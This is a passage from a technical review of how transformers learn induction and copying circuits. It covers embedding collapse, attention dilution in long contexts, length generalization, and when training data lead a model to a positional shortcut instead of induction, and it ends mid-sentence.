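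The collapse also appears in Google's Gemma 3 language models, whose vocabulary of 262,144 tokens includes 99 that are unused. In the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, the average cosine similarity is 0.78 among unused tokens and 0.09 among used ones. In the largest model, the averages are 0.24 and 0.01. The smallest model's embeddings have 1,152 dimensions, so $V/d$ is about 228, and by that ratio alone the model should have little difficulty with unseen tokens. But when Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned it on logic puzzles, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with unused tokens as symbols, and fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

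### Resetting the embeddings

Collapse can't be the only obstacle, because models also fail on fresh random vectors. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) calls success on such vectors structural in-context learning. The researchers tested checkpoints from the training of BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, on sentences such as "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective. They used a small classifier to identify, from BERT's internal activity, which vector replaced the noun and which replaced the adjective. The classifier's accuracy rose early in BERT's training and later fell to chance.

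Small models trained on an artificial version of the task similarly lost the ability to handle random vectors but mostly kept in-context learning with familiar tokens. The test vectors were new, so they had not collapsed. More likely, the rest of the network had come to depend on what training stores in the embeddings.

Anand and colleagues countered this with active forgetting, an existing method that replaces all embeddings with new random ones at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps. The other weights must then work with whatever embeddings are drawn. The small models became nearly perfect on random vectors not seen in training. Weight regularization, which earlier work had used to preserve ordinary in-context learning, did not produce this generalization.

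Resetting the embeddings also lengthens the table. In the experiments of Lazić and colleagues, 150 symbols in 1,024 dimensions give a ratio $V/d$ of only 0.15. Drawing new embeddings every 100 steps over 50,000 steps produces 75,000 different vectors, which would raise the ratio to 73 if the matching matrix retained them all. It probably retains fewer, since without the extra copying head, resetting worked only with a sufficiently varied set of symbols.

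But a model whose embeddings keep changing can't store anything about words in them, so Anand and colleagues also tried stopping the resets partway through training. Their models then memorized the common tokens and still used the context for rare and unseen ones. This worked less well in the logic puzzles, which involve many more symbols. When Lazić and colleagues stopped the resets after 10,000 steps, the standard model soon lost its ability to handle unseen symbols. Models with the extra copying head kept that ability, except with the smallest set of symbols, even though the unseen embeddings had collapsed again to a similarity of about 0.9. Their attention was apparently sharp enough to pick up the small differences that remained.

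Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values also let models generalize to unseen symbols, but it considerably raised the loss on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning with some tokens randomized may suit existing language models better. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings after every step. The model became much better at simple syllogisms about a subject represented by a random vector and did about as well as before on familiar words.

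Language models rarely have to process an entirely new token, because they split unfamiliar words into known pieces. In a preliminary experiment, Lazić and colleagues tested models on symbols that were new combinations of several familiar letters. Embedding collapse is not a factor in this setting. The models handled new symbols well up to the longest length in their training data, but did worse on symbols just one letter longer, often cutting off the end.

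## Does a learned induction circuit still work in longer contexts?

Song and colleagues tested their copying model on longer repeated passages, but kept every sequence at 64 tokens, the length used in training. In a longer sequence, the previous-token head may fail to write tags at later positions. The correct position also competes with more positions for attention in both heads, and the current token has usually appeared more times, followed by different tokens.

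### Weak tags at late positions

A transformer with absolute positions needs a separate stored pair for each position $t$, linking it to $t-1$. Wang and Sato use a theorem of Bietti and colleagues to show that training stores these pairs unevenly. In the theorem's setting, one trigger token occurs twice in a sequence of $T$ tokens, the second time at the very end, and the model must predict its successor. All $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Training takes a single gradient step on each of the circuit's three matrices, ending with the QK matrix of the previous-token head. That matrix then links position $t$ to $t-1$ with strength

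$$p_t^\top W_{QK}^{(1)}\, p_{t-1} \approx \frac{\eta\,\alpha\alpha'(T-1)}{T^2\,t}\left\{P(t_q=t-1)\Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{1}{V}\Big)\right\},$$

where $p_t$ is the vector for position $t$, $\eta$ is the step size, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are constants, and $t_q$ is the position of the first trigger.

The factor $1/t$ arises because the untrained head attends equally to all $t$ available tokens. Under softmax, a small change in one token's score then changes that token's weight in proportion to $\frac{1}{t}(1-\frac{1}{t})$, so late positions get a weaker training signal. If the first trigger is equally likely to come just before position 20 or just before position 200, the pair for position 200 ends up about a tenth as strong as the pair for position 20. In data where triggers are common, the first one usually comes early, which weakens the late pairs further.

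With relative positions, the head learns one association per token with "one step back", and all positions contribute to it. Apart from some smaller terms, Wang and Sato find that its strength is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t_q+1}\right],$$

where the average runs over the training sequences. Sequences with an early first trigger still contribute most, but the average is a single number that applies everywhere, so the head looks back as strongly at position 2,000 as at position 20. The price is the failure on unseen tokens described earlier.

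Wang and Sato compared the two encodings in two-layer transformers trained for 1,000 steps on the Shakespeare letter task, with five random triggers per sequence. With training sequences of 256 tokens, the relative model stored over 90% of the desired associations. The absolute model lacked most of those for positions between 128 and 256, although its training sequences reached that far. They then trained both kinds of model on 128 tokens and tested them on 256:

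| Position encoding | Accuracy, positions up to 128 | Accuracy, positions up to 256 | Previous-token score up to 128 | Previous-token score up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The figures for 256 include the first 128 positions. If both halves counted equally, accuracy in the new half would be about 76% for the absolute model and 92% for the relative one. The absolute model's accuracy falls much less than its previous-token score, probably because most triggers first occur early, where the tags are good. The circuit can still find that early pair when the trigger repeats later. Wang and Sato point to the worst case, a trigger that first appears after position 128, where the circuit has no usable tag.

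Longer training might strengthen the weak pairs within the training length, since the theory covers only three gradient steps and the experiment only 1,000. But it can't store a pair for a position that never occurs in training. A common remedy is to start training examples at random positions in the context window, so that training updates every position vector. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained their models this way in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, so their tests on longer inputs did not depend on untrained position vectors.

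### Attention spreads over more tokens

Suppose that the right position scores $b$ higher than the $N-1$ others, which all score the same. Softmax gives it a weight of

$$\frac{e^b}{e^b+N-1} .$$

For $b=8$, this is 0.98 in a context of 64 tokens and 0.42 in a context of 4,096. To keep a weight $w$ as the context grows, the head needs

$$b=\log(N-1)+\log\frac{w}{1-w},$$

or about 12.2 for a weight of 0.98 at 4,096 tokens. The advantage must grow with $\log N$, but the weights are fixed after training, so the circuit keeps whatever margin it learned on shorter sequences.

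An attention weight of 0.42 can still be enough to make the right symbol the top prediction. The other 0.58 is spread over 4,095 tokens, and if those are divided evenly among 64 symbols, they add less than 0.01 to each symbol. But the dilution compounds across layers. A previous-token head that puts only 0.42 of its attention on the right token writes a tag at 42% strength. If a full-strength tag would give the induction head an advantage of 8, this one gives about 3.4 (assuming no normalization between the layers), and a match near the end of the 4,096 tokens gets less than 1% of the attention.

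Wang and Sato work out an extreme case, an idealized circuit in which every stored pair has strength 1. Its previous-token head gives the preceding token a weight of $e/(t+e-1)$, about 4% at position 64 and 1% at position 256. Early pairs therefore leave stronger tags than late ones. Suppose that the last token, $q$, has occurred twice before, followed by $v_1$ at position $t_1$ and by $v_2$ at a later position $t_2$, and that the model learned nothing in training that favours either. The induction head then scores the later pair higher only if

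$$t_2-t_1<\frac{t_1+e-1}{e} .$$

With $t_1=100$, the later pair must come within 37 positions of the earlier one to win, so a successor at position 100 beats one at position 150. The later pair can win at all only because the diffuse attention at $t_2$ also picks up the earlier $q$. This dependence on position disappears when the stored pairs are strong enough, but the strength required again depends on the context length.

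Some designs protect the previous-token head from dilution. Wang and Sato show that a three-layer transformer can implement the circuit without any position encoding. Its first layer works out each token's position from a marker at the start of the sequence. In the second layer, position $s$ gets a score of $Cs$, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. The previous token therefore always scores $C$ higher than the one before it, which gives it an attention weight of at least $1-e^{-C}$ at any context length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) more simply uses a local head that can attend only one position back, so the previous token gets all of its attention. In both designs, the induction head still has to search the whole context.

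### More occurrences to choose from

If tokens come evenly from a vocabulary of $V$, a context of $N$ tokens contains about $N/V$ occurrences of any given token. With 64 symbols, that means about one at $N=64$ and 64 at $N=4{,}096$. In Wang and Sato's circuit with strong stored pairs, the context adds to the logit of $v$ an amount proportional to

$$\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'}f(v')},$$

where $f(v)$ counts how often $v$ has followed the current token. (The full formula has a small correction for sequences that begin with the current token.) This is sensible if each successor is a fresh random draw. In copying, however, only one of the earlier occurrences is the right one, and the circuit gives it the same weight as the accidental matches.

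Matching the last $n$ tokens instead of one reduces the expected number of accidental matches to about $N/V^n$. With $V = 64$ symbols and $N = 4{,}096$ tokens, that is one match for pairs and 1/64 for triples. Jelassi and colleagues built a copying mechanism on this idea in *Repeat After Me* (2024). According to *Copying Under Repetition*, their two-layer construction copies strings up to length $L$ as long as no run of $n$ tokens occurs twice, and the numerical precision it needs grows only as $\log\log L$. Their error measure covers the first $L$ output tokens, so it doesn't test whether the model stops at the right place.

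Repetition is harmless if the task is to output all successors instead of one. In the induction task of *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, the output at each position has one entry per letter, which is 1 if that letter has already followed the current one. At the third letter of "abac", the entry for b is 1, and further occurrences of "ab" don't change it.

### Which copying and recall tasks extend to longer inputs

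Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained on a task will probably work on longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language, solves the task at every length, and if the training data rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on longer inputs. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can compare positions or step to a neighbouring one, but cannot do other arithmetic with them.

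Copying a string of distinct tokens has such a program, because each token can look up its only earlier occurrence and take the successor. Models trained on strings of up to 40 distinct tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings used only two symbols, which must repeat, copying did not generalize to longer strings. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic on positions that the task then requires. The two tasks clearly differ, although 50 tokens is not far beyond 40. Generalization also depended on varied training lengths. In a counting task that otherwise generalized well, models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all, presumably because a positional shortcut was enough to solve the training examples.

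The conjecture doesn't account for dilution, because Zhou and colleagues allow infinite weights, which let attention stay on one token in a context of any size. They don't expect trained models to be perfect at every length, partly because of noisy optimization and finite precision.

Huang and colleagues proved part of this in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025). *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result and applies it to copying and recall. The framework uses a related language, C-RASP[pos], which restricts arithmetic and the use of positions. If a program in this language solves a task, a transformer with absolute positional encodings or none provably generalizes to longer inputs, under an idealized model of training. The evidence that models fail when no such program exists is mostly experimental.

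For recall, Veitsman and colleagues prove that the answer depends on which occurrence of a repeated token the task asks about. A program in the language can find the token after the *first* occurrence. One head marks first occurrences by checking at each position whether the same token has appeared before, and an induction circuit then searches only among those. No program in the language can do this for the *last* occurrence, because it would also have to recognize strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is an a, which is provably impossible.

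In Sanford and colleagues' version of the induction task, the model must find the last earlier occurrence of the current token. Their two-layer construction needs more precision as the length grows, so it gives a suitable network for each maximum length, not one network for all lengths. A model can therefore learn the task well at its training lengths and still fail beyond them.

To test these predictions, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters separately on each task. Training inputs had up to 100 tokens, again with random shifts in position, and test inputs had 101 to 200. In the recall tests, every occurrence of the queried token was in the first half of the context, so the model had to attend to tokens far back.

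| Task | Program for all lengths? | Result at 101–200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copy distinct tokens, forwards or backwards | Yes | Perfect |
| Copy tokens that may repeat, forwards or backwards | No | Accuracy drops |
| Find the neighbour of a token that occurs once | Yes | Perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a token's first occurrence | Yes | Perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a token's last occurrence | No | Accuracy drops |

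The results match the theory in every row, although they come from one model and only from training runs whose loss reached zero. When Veitsman and colleagues removed the induction heads, accuracy at copying distinct tokens forwards fell to zero, so the model's success depended on the circuit. Doubling the length adds only modest dilution, however. It raises the required advantage $b$ by $\log 2$, or about 0.7, so a circuit with a small margin to spare would pass.

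Veitsman and colleagues also asked several pretrained language models to copy paragraphs of shuffled pseudo-Latin filler text, each about 500 tokens long. Errors almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens in different places in the paragraph. Filler text uses few distinct words, so many of its tokens probably have this property anyway, which makes the pattern somewhat less informative. The same models copied passages from recent research papers without error.

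### Copying by position instead of content

When repetition makes matching by content unreliable, a model can instead track how much of the string it has copied. In the extreme case, a string of identical letters, each next letter is obvious, but the model has to stop at the right point. *Copying Under Repetition* proves that some transformers cannot do this for long strings, however wide they are. The proof covers models with no position encoding and models whose only position information is a penalty on attention scores that levels off with distance.

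The proof relies on rounding. Softmax adds up one term per token, and when the terms are identical, a rounded running total eventually stops changing. For example, in a number format with eight significant binary digits, adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again. With $p$ bits of precision, this happens after at most $2^p$ additions, and each layer adds its own delay. Once the run is long enough, adding another letter doesn't change the prediction, so a model that has correctly produced the last letter will produce another and keep going. The proof assumes the computer adds the terms one by one from left to right at limited precision. With exact sums, the attention given to the run could still depend on its length.

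Experiments show similar failures in models that the proof doesn't cover. *Copying Under Repetition* describes six-layer transformers with five standard ways of handling position, trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that limit, their average accuracy on random strings was between 75% and 100%, but on strings of one repeated letter it was below 26% for all five methods. So length and repetition together caused failures even within the training range. Current large language models copy random letters almost perfectly, but they sometimes write too many or too few letters when copying a long run of one letter.

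A two-layer model with a different position encoding solved the task. Its first layer can attend to the marker that opens the current segment, either the original string or the copy, and rotate the vector it reads there by an angle that depends on the distance to the marker. The four heads have periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, and each encodes the remainder when the distance is divided by its period. Together, the remainders identify every distance below $5\cdot7\cdot11\cdot13=5{,}005$. The second layer can then attend to the next token to copy, which is one step further from the original's marker than the current token is from the copy's marker. If the original has ended, the second layer attends to the end marker at that position, and the model stops.

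This model copied all three kinds of test string perfectly at every tested length up to 2,000 letters. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, lengths it had never seen in training, its average accuracy was at least 98%. At 5,008 letters, where the remainders have begun to repeat, accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. The sharp drop suggests that the trained model copied by position. Unlike a positional shortcut with a fixed distance, this method measures position from a marker, so it works for strings of any length below the limit. But it needs markers at the start of both the original and the copy. Ordinary text has no such markers when a name comes up again, so the model has to find the earlier occurrence by its content.

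*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trains a model that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems and supervision only on the final answer. This method can solve copying with repeated tokens, and on the tasks tested, the looped models handled longer inputs better than the baselines. They need more steps for longer inputs, whereas an induction circuit does its lookup in two layers at any length.

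## How varied must training sequences be to prevent a positional shortcut?

If the token to copy always sits in a predictable place, a model can fit its training data by position alone and never learn an induction circuit. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues work out how much that place has to vary for a small transformer. They prove that whether the model learns the positional shortcut or an induction circuit depends on the distribution of distances in the training data and the number of trigger tokens.

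### A task with two perfect solutions

Each training sequence consists of $\ell$ filler tokens, a trigger, its output, another $\ell$ filler tokens, and the trigger again. The model must then predict the output. The trigger comes from a set of $N_{\text{trg}}$ tokens, and the output and filler come from the rest of the vocabulary. The length $\ell$ varies between sequences, but the two stretches of filler within a training sequence are always equally long.

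With $\ell=3$, a sequence might be C D E A B F G H A, where A is the trigger and B the answer. The last A is at position $T=2\ell+3=9$, and B is at the middle position, $\ell+2=(T+1)/2=5$. B is in the middle for every $\ell$, so both "copy the middle token" and the induction rule give the right answer on every training sequence. The test sequences have unequal gaps. In C A B D E F G H A, the middle token is E, so only the induction rule gives B.

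Kawata and colleagues count a model as generalizing out of distribution only if its top prediction is right for every pair of gaps that fits into the maximum length.

### What two gradient steps store

The model has one attention layer with one head. Normally an earlier layer would have to tag each position with the previous token, but here the input already contains that tag. The input at each position $s$ consists of three one-hot vectors side by side: $p_s$ for the position, $e_k$ for the token $k$ at that position, and $e'_j$ for the token $j$ just before it. Each has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the vectors for different positions or different tokens are orthogonal.

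All weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step on the OV matrix, which here writes directly to the logits, and then one on the QK matrix.

Before the first step, the head attends equally to all $T$ positions, and the model assigns every token the same probability. The gradient for the OV matrix depends on which inputs occur together with which answers. The only inputs that carry information about the answer are the output token at position $\ell+2$ and the tag for it at position $\ell+3$. After the step, the OV matrix raises the logit of a token $k$ when the head attends to $k$ or to the position right after it.

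Attending to position $\ell+2$ or $\ell+3$ now makes the right answer more likely. The second step therefore links the contents of the final position, which are its position vector $p_T$ and the trigger $w$, to the contents of those two positions. Position $\ell+2$ contains its own position vector, the answer and the tag for $w$. Links to particular answers nearly average out because the answer varies between sequences, but the links to positions and to the trigger's tag remain.

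Let $q_\ell$ be the probability of gap $\ell$ in the training data and $T_\ell=2\ell+3$. Apart from some smaller corrections, the learned matrix is proportional to

$$W_{QK}\;\propto\;\underbrace{\sum_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{T_\ell}\;p_{T_\ell}\,(p_{\ell+2}+p_{\ell+3})^\top}_{\text{positional shortcut}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}}\Big(\sum_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{T_\ell}\Big)\sum_{w} e_w\, {e'_w}^{\top}}_{\text{induction}}\;+\;\text{cross terms}.$$

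The cross terms link triggers to positions and positions to tags. The factor $1/T_\ell$ again appears because the untrained head attends evenly, so the signal is weaker for longer sequences.

The positional part has a separate entry for each gap, so a wider range of gaps leaves each entry weaker. The induction part has one entry linking each trigger to its tag, and every sequence with that trigger strengthens it, whatever the gap. But each sequence trains only one trigger, so the induction part is divided among $N_{\text{trg}}$ entries. All triggers share the positional entries, so adding triggers doesn't weaken them.

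Kawata and colleagues show both cases in a model with 16 tokens, two of them triggers. When every gap was 3, the trained matrix had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker induction part. The formula gives $1/9$ for the positional entry and half that for each induction entry. When they drew the gaps uniformly from 3 to 8, the positional links were fainter and the induction part dominated. The formula then gives $\frac16\cdot\frac19\approx 0.019$ for the strongest positional entry and 0.038 for each induction entry.

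### The max-sum ratio

Suppose that a test sequence with unequal gaps is as long as a training sequence with gap $\ell$. Leaving out the cross terms, the middle position gets a score proportional to $q_\ell/T_\ell$, and the position after the first trigger gets one proportional to $\frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}}\sum_{\ell'} q_{\ell'}/T_{\ell'}$. The right position wins at every length if the largest $q_\ell/T_\ell$ is smaller than the sum of them all divided by $N_{\text{trg}}$. Since $T_\ell$ grows in proportion to $\ell$, apart from a constant, the paper replaces one with the other and defines the max-sum ratio

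$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The main theorem gives two thresholds for $R$, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The trained model generalizes OOD when $R$ is below the lower threshold and fails on some test sequences when $R$ is above the upper one. The theorem doesn't specify the constants or what happens between the thresholds. It also assumes that the vocabulary is much larger than the context, so that few filler tokens repeat by accident.

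The proof of failure uses one bad sequence, in which every filler token is the same token $u$. The head attends to the middle, where the token is $u$, and therefore predicts $u$. So while the first half of the theorem guarantees success on every allowed sequence, the second half guarantees only that at least one sequence fails.

The transition is sharp because the theorem requires a very large step on the QK matrix. A large step multiplies all the attention scores, and softmax then gives nearly all the attention to the highest one. Even a modest advantage of one part over the other therefore almost entirely determines where the attention goes.

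With a single gap, $R$ is 1. With $K$ different gaps, $R$ can't be less than $1/K$, because the largest of $K$ numbers is at least their average. The threshold therefore requires the number of different gaps to grow at least in proportion to the number of triggers. This threshold concerns only the variety of distances. The threshold of about 740 in Song and colleagues' copying task was for the variety of repeated passages, in data where the distances already varied.

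### Longer gaps or a wider range?

The table compares some training distributions. The last column is a rough measure of the compute required, since the amount of computation in attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

| Gaps in training | Max-sum ratio | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 9 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.27 | 33 |
| 3 to 14, equally likely | 0.19 | 84 |
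| 13 to 18, equally likely | 0.20 | 243 |
| 1 to 31, equally likely | 0.25 | 336 |
| 1 to 4, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 10 |

Gaps from 13 to 18 give a lower ratio than gaps from 3 to 8, although both ranges contain six values. When gaps run from 3 to 8, gap 3 counts $8/3\approx 2.7$ times as much as gap 8, so one positional entry stands out. When they run from 13 to 18, the strongest entry is only 1.4 times the weakest, and the ratio is closer to its minimum of $1/6$.

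Widening a range adds longer gaps, each of which contributes less to the sum than the one before. If the gaps run from 1 to $K$ and are equally likely, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K}\approx\frac{1}{\log K+0.58}.$$

Reaching $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ requires the longest gap, $K$, to grow exponentially with the number of triggers. If there are 10 triggers and the threshold is exactly $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, the gaps would have to run from 1 to 12,367. If the shortest gap is 10 instead of 1, a range from 10 to 26 is enough.

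Kawata and colleagues conclude that longer contexts reduce the ratio much more effectively than a wider range. This is true when there are many triggers and the range starts with very short gaps. With only a handful of triggers, widening the range can work better. In the table, extending the range from 3–8 to 3–14 lowers the ratio slightly more than moving it to 13–18, with about a third of the compute.

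### The cheapest distribution

If the gaps needn't be equally likely, training sequences can reach the threshold with a much smaller average squared gap. The problem is to minimize this average, $\sum_\ell q_\ell\ell^2$, while keeping the ratio at or below $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The paper solves it with the standard optimality conditions for linear programs, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

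Let $a_\ell$ be the share of gap $\ell$ in the sum $\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell$. The shares add up to 1, and none may exceed $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. Since $q_\ell$ is proportional to $\ell a_\ell$, the cost is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell^3 a_\ell}{\sum_\ell \ell\, a_\ell}.$$

The ratio is smallest when the $N_{\text{trg}}$ shortest gaps each get the full share of $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, which makes it $N_{\text{trg}}(N_{\text{trg}}+1)/2$. Any other permitted choice moves some of this share from a gap $i\le N_{\text{trg}}$ to a gap $j>N_{\text{trg}}$. Each unit moved adds $j^3-i^3$ to the numerator and $j-i$ to the denominator. The quotient of these two changes, $i^2+ij+j^2$, is greater than $(N_{\text{trg}}+1)^2$ and so greater than the starting ratio, which means that every such move raises the ratio.

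The shares are equal when $q_\ell/\ell$ is constant, so each gap's probability is proportional to its length. For four triggers, the gaps 1, 2, 3 and 4 get probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean squared gap is then 10, compared with 336 for equally likely gaps from 1 to 31. If the same four gaps were equally likely, the ratio would be 0.48 instead of 0.25.

This works better as a rule of thumb than as an exact recipe. The proof of the threshold assumes gaps of at least 4, but the optimal distribution always includes gaps of 1 to 3 when there are three or more triggers. The formula also uses $\ell$ in place of $T_\ell$, which matters at such short gaps. With the actual lengths of 5, 7, 9 and 11, the ratio for four triggers is 0.31.

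The calculation also counts only the cost per sequence, not how many sequences training needs. A second theorem covers training on a finite sample. For the OV step, it asks for a number of sequences that grows, apart from logarithms, with

$$\frac{N^5}{N_{\text{trg}}^2}\left(\frac{\sum_\ell\sqrt{q_\ell}}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. Moving the gaps from 3–8 to 13–18 makes this number about ten times as large. But it is only a sufficient number, and probably a very generous one. For 16 tokens and two triggers, the first factor alone is about 262,000, and the experiments worked with 8,192 sequences.

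### Accuracy and errors in the experiments

Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model, again with one step per matrix, on many ranges of gaps between 3 and 15, with all gaps in a range equally likely. Each test sequence had the same length as an equal-gap sequence but a different position for the first trigger, so there was always a middle token for the shortcut to copy. With the shortest gap fixed, accuracy tended to rise as the longest gap increased. Models with more triggers needed a wider range to succeed. Both results agree with the theory.

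The test was somewhat easier than the theorem's worst case because it left out sequences whose length matched the shortest training gap. When all gaps are equally likely, the shortcut is strongest at that length. For gaps from 3 to 8, the shortest gap contributes 0.27 of the sum, while the largest contribution among the gaps included in the test is 0.21.

The theory predicts two kinds of error, and both occurred. In the first, the model outputs the token in the middle of the test sequence, as if the gaps were equal. This error was most common when the range of gaps was narrow.

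In the second error, the model outputs the token at the position where the answer stood in the shortest training sequences, regardless of the length of the test sequence. The cross terms can explain this, because they link each trigger directly to the positions where answers stood in training, most strongly for the shortest sequences. Unlike the main positional part, these links are divided among the triggers, which fits the authors' expectation that this error is most likely when there are few triggers. Both errors became rarer as the longest gap increased. The measured rates are slightly too high, because a wrongly chosen position can hold the right token by chance.

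A second experiment came closer to ordinary training. The model had three layers, each with one head and a feed-forward part, and its input did not contain the previous token. The AdamW optimizer trained all the weights together on 32,768 sequences with a single trigger token. The shortest gap ranged from 4 to 20 and the longest from 4 to 40. As the gaps became more varied, OOD accuracy again improved and both kinds of error declined, but the transition was less sharp.

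This experiment supports the general trend but not the exact threshold. It used only one trigger, so it can't show whether the required variety grows with the number of triggers. Training also stopped as soon as accuracy on familiar sequences exceeded 90%, so the result describes models that had only just learned the task.

### How far the proof reaches

Supplying the previous token by hand probably favours the induction rule, because it lets the induction part of the one-layer model start growing in the same step as the positional shortcut. An ordinary transformer first has to form a previous-token head, and until it does, the second head can learn the shortcut but not the induction rule. It may therefore need more varied data than the threshold suggests. This paper leaves open how the two layers learn together, though other work has proved guarantees for two-layer models.

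The induction part is also a lookup table with one entry per trigger, and the test uses the same triggers as training, so the theorem doesn't cover unseen tokens. More triggers make the task harder here because the signal is divided among more entries, whereas more varied tokens helped models match unseen ones. Dividing the signal might do less harm if the embeddings overlapped instead of being one-hot.

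A third limit is that the proof covers only one step per matrix. It shows which part is stronger at the start, but later steps could change that. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a case in which they do. Its models could at first do well enough by attending to one fixed position, but had to learn a rule about the parity of a sum to generalize. With highly imbalanced data, two layers and two heads, 77% of the training runs abandoned the shortcut and generalized, driven by the examples that the shortcut got wrong. The equal-gap task has no such examples, so once the shortcut has fitted the training data, almost nothing in the loss favours the induction rule. Real text is full of unequal distances, so a positional rule would keep causing errors.

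*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) already uses the max-sum ratio to interpret models of early word learning. Given these limits, the ratio can suggest an explanation for those models but can't predict a threshold.

### Other ways of encoding position

The proof also relies on absolute positions, which let the model store "from position 9, look at position 5" as a separate entry. A head that uses only relative distances can't store the middle-token rule this way, because the distance from the last trigger back to the middle, $\ell+1$, changes with the length. To fit training data with several gaps by position, it would first need another way to find the start of the sequence. But if the distance never changes, "go back four places" is a natural rule for such a head.

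Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) tested such fixed-distance rules in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*. They trained a one-layer head on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of places back. When copying the token one place back, the head with rotary encoding still had an accuracy of 0.83 at 48 tokens. With learned absolute positions, accuracy fell to about 0.07 at unseen lengths, barely above the chance level of 0.05.

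With rotary encoding, the head attended most to the token at the correct distance at every context length, and accuracy fell only because longer contexts spread its attention over more tokens. The head with absolute position encoding kept attending to positions within the training range.

A positional shortcut can therefore pass a test on longer inputs, so the test must also change the distance to the answer to distinguish the shortcut from an induction circuit. Singh and colleagues did not study a two-layer induction circuit, in which matching content would determine that distance. For the lookup task itself, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that models generalize to inputs of more than 32 tokens only with certain position encodings.

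Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, varied the copying distance but kept the context at 256 tokens. Their eight-layer models had to copy a passage of ten random tokens after a delay. One control token marked the end of the passage and another marked where the copy should begin. In training, these tokens were 15 to 25 places apart. All the models did well at these distances but worse at longer ones. Models with rotary encoding did worst and those without any position encoding did best, although smaller models without position encoding struggled even at the trained distances.

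The poor result for rotary encoding is compatible with its success in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, because a rule tied to an exact distance carries over to a longer sequence but fails at a new distance. An induction circuit that matched the last two or three tokens could have copied most of the passage at any distance, so the larger models probably also relied at least partly on distance. Examining the attention heads would settle this, but Nevermann and Gros did not do so.

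Nevermann and Gros also varied the range of training distances, from 0–5 up to 0–50. Wider ranges led to more correct copying beyond the training range, but the gain grew more slowly than the range. In the theory of Kawata and colleagues, a model that crosses the threshold generalizes to every distance within the maximum length. Nevermann and Gros found no such jump, though they say their data don't rule out a minimum diversity below which models fail to generalize.

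## Which theorems guarantee that a trained induction circuit generalizes?

The proof by Kawata and colleagues covers a single layer trained for one gradient step per matrix. A few other proofs cover the training of both layers of an induction circuit until the loss is close to its minimum. These other proofs guarantee good predictions on one kind of unfamiliar data, sequences of known tokens with new statistics.

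### The common recipe

The training data in these proofs come from random Markov chains. In the simplest kind of Markov chain, the probability of the next token depends only on the current token, so a table of transition probabilities $\pi(s'|s)$ describes the whole chain. Each training sequence has its own randomly drawn table. The model is not given the table and has to estimate it from the sequence.

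In the sequence A B A C A B A B A, A occurs four times before the last position, followed by B three times and by C once. A circuit that counts the successors of A therefore predicts B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. It makes this prediction whatever chains it saw in training, because its weights hold only the method of counting. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) calls the head in such a circuit a statistical induction head.

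The estimate of 3/4 may still be poor. If the true probability were 3/4, an estimate from four occurrences would have a standard error of about 0.22. The error on a new chain therefore has two sources: the trained weights may not count exactly, and the observed frequencies may differ from the chain's transition probabilities. By standard statistical results, the second error is small when the sequence is long and every token appears often enough.

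For the first, the proofs analyze a transformer reduced to the few weights that the circuit needs, with these weights trained one group at a time. Each group converges to a pattern, such as "look one position back", that depends on the task and is the same for all chains.

### How the gradient finds the right position

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) study a slightly more general task. Each position $i$ has at most one parent $p(i)$, an earlier position whose token determines the probabilities at $i$. In a Markov chain, the parent is always the previous position. In another version, the tokens come in pairs, like questions and answers, and only the second token in each pair has a parent. The parents are the same in every sequence, but the transition table changes. The last token is random, and the model must predict what follows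 it.

When they trained two-layer transformers with all weights free, only three blocks of weights grew large. Their reduced model fixes one of these, which outputs the attended tokens, and trains the other two. With $T$ positions and $S$ different tokens, $A^{(1)}$ is a $T \times T$ matrix that decides which position each position attends to in the first layer. $A^{(2)}$ is an $S \times S$ matrix that compares the last token with the tags written by the first layer. The model's prediction is

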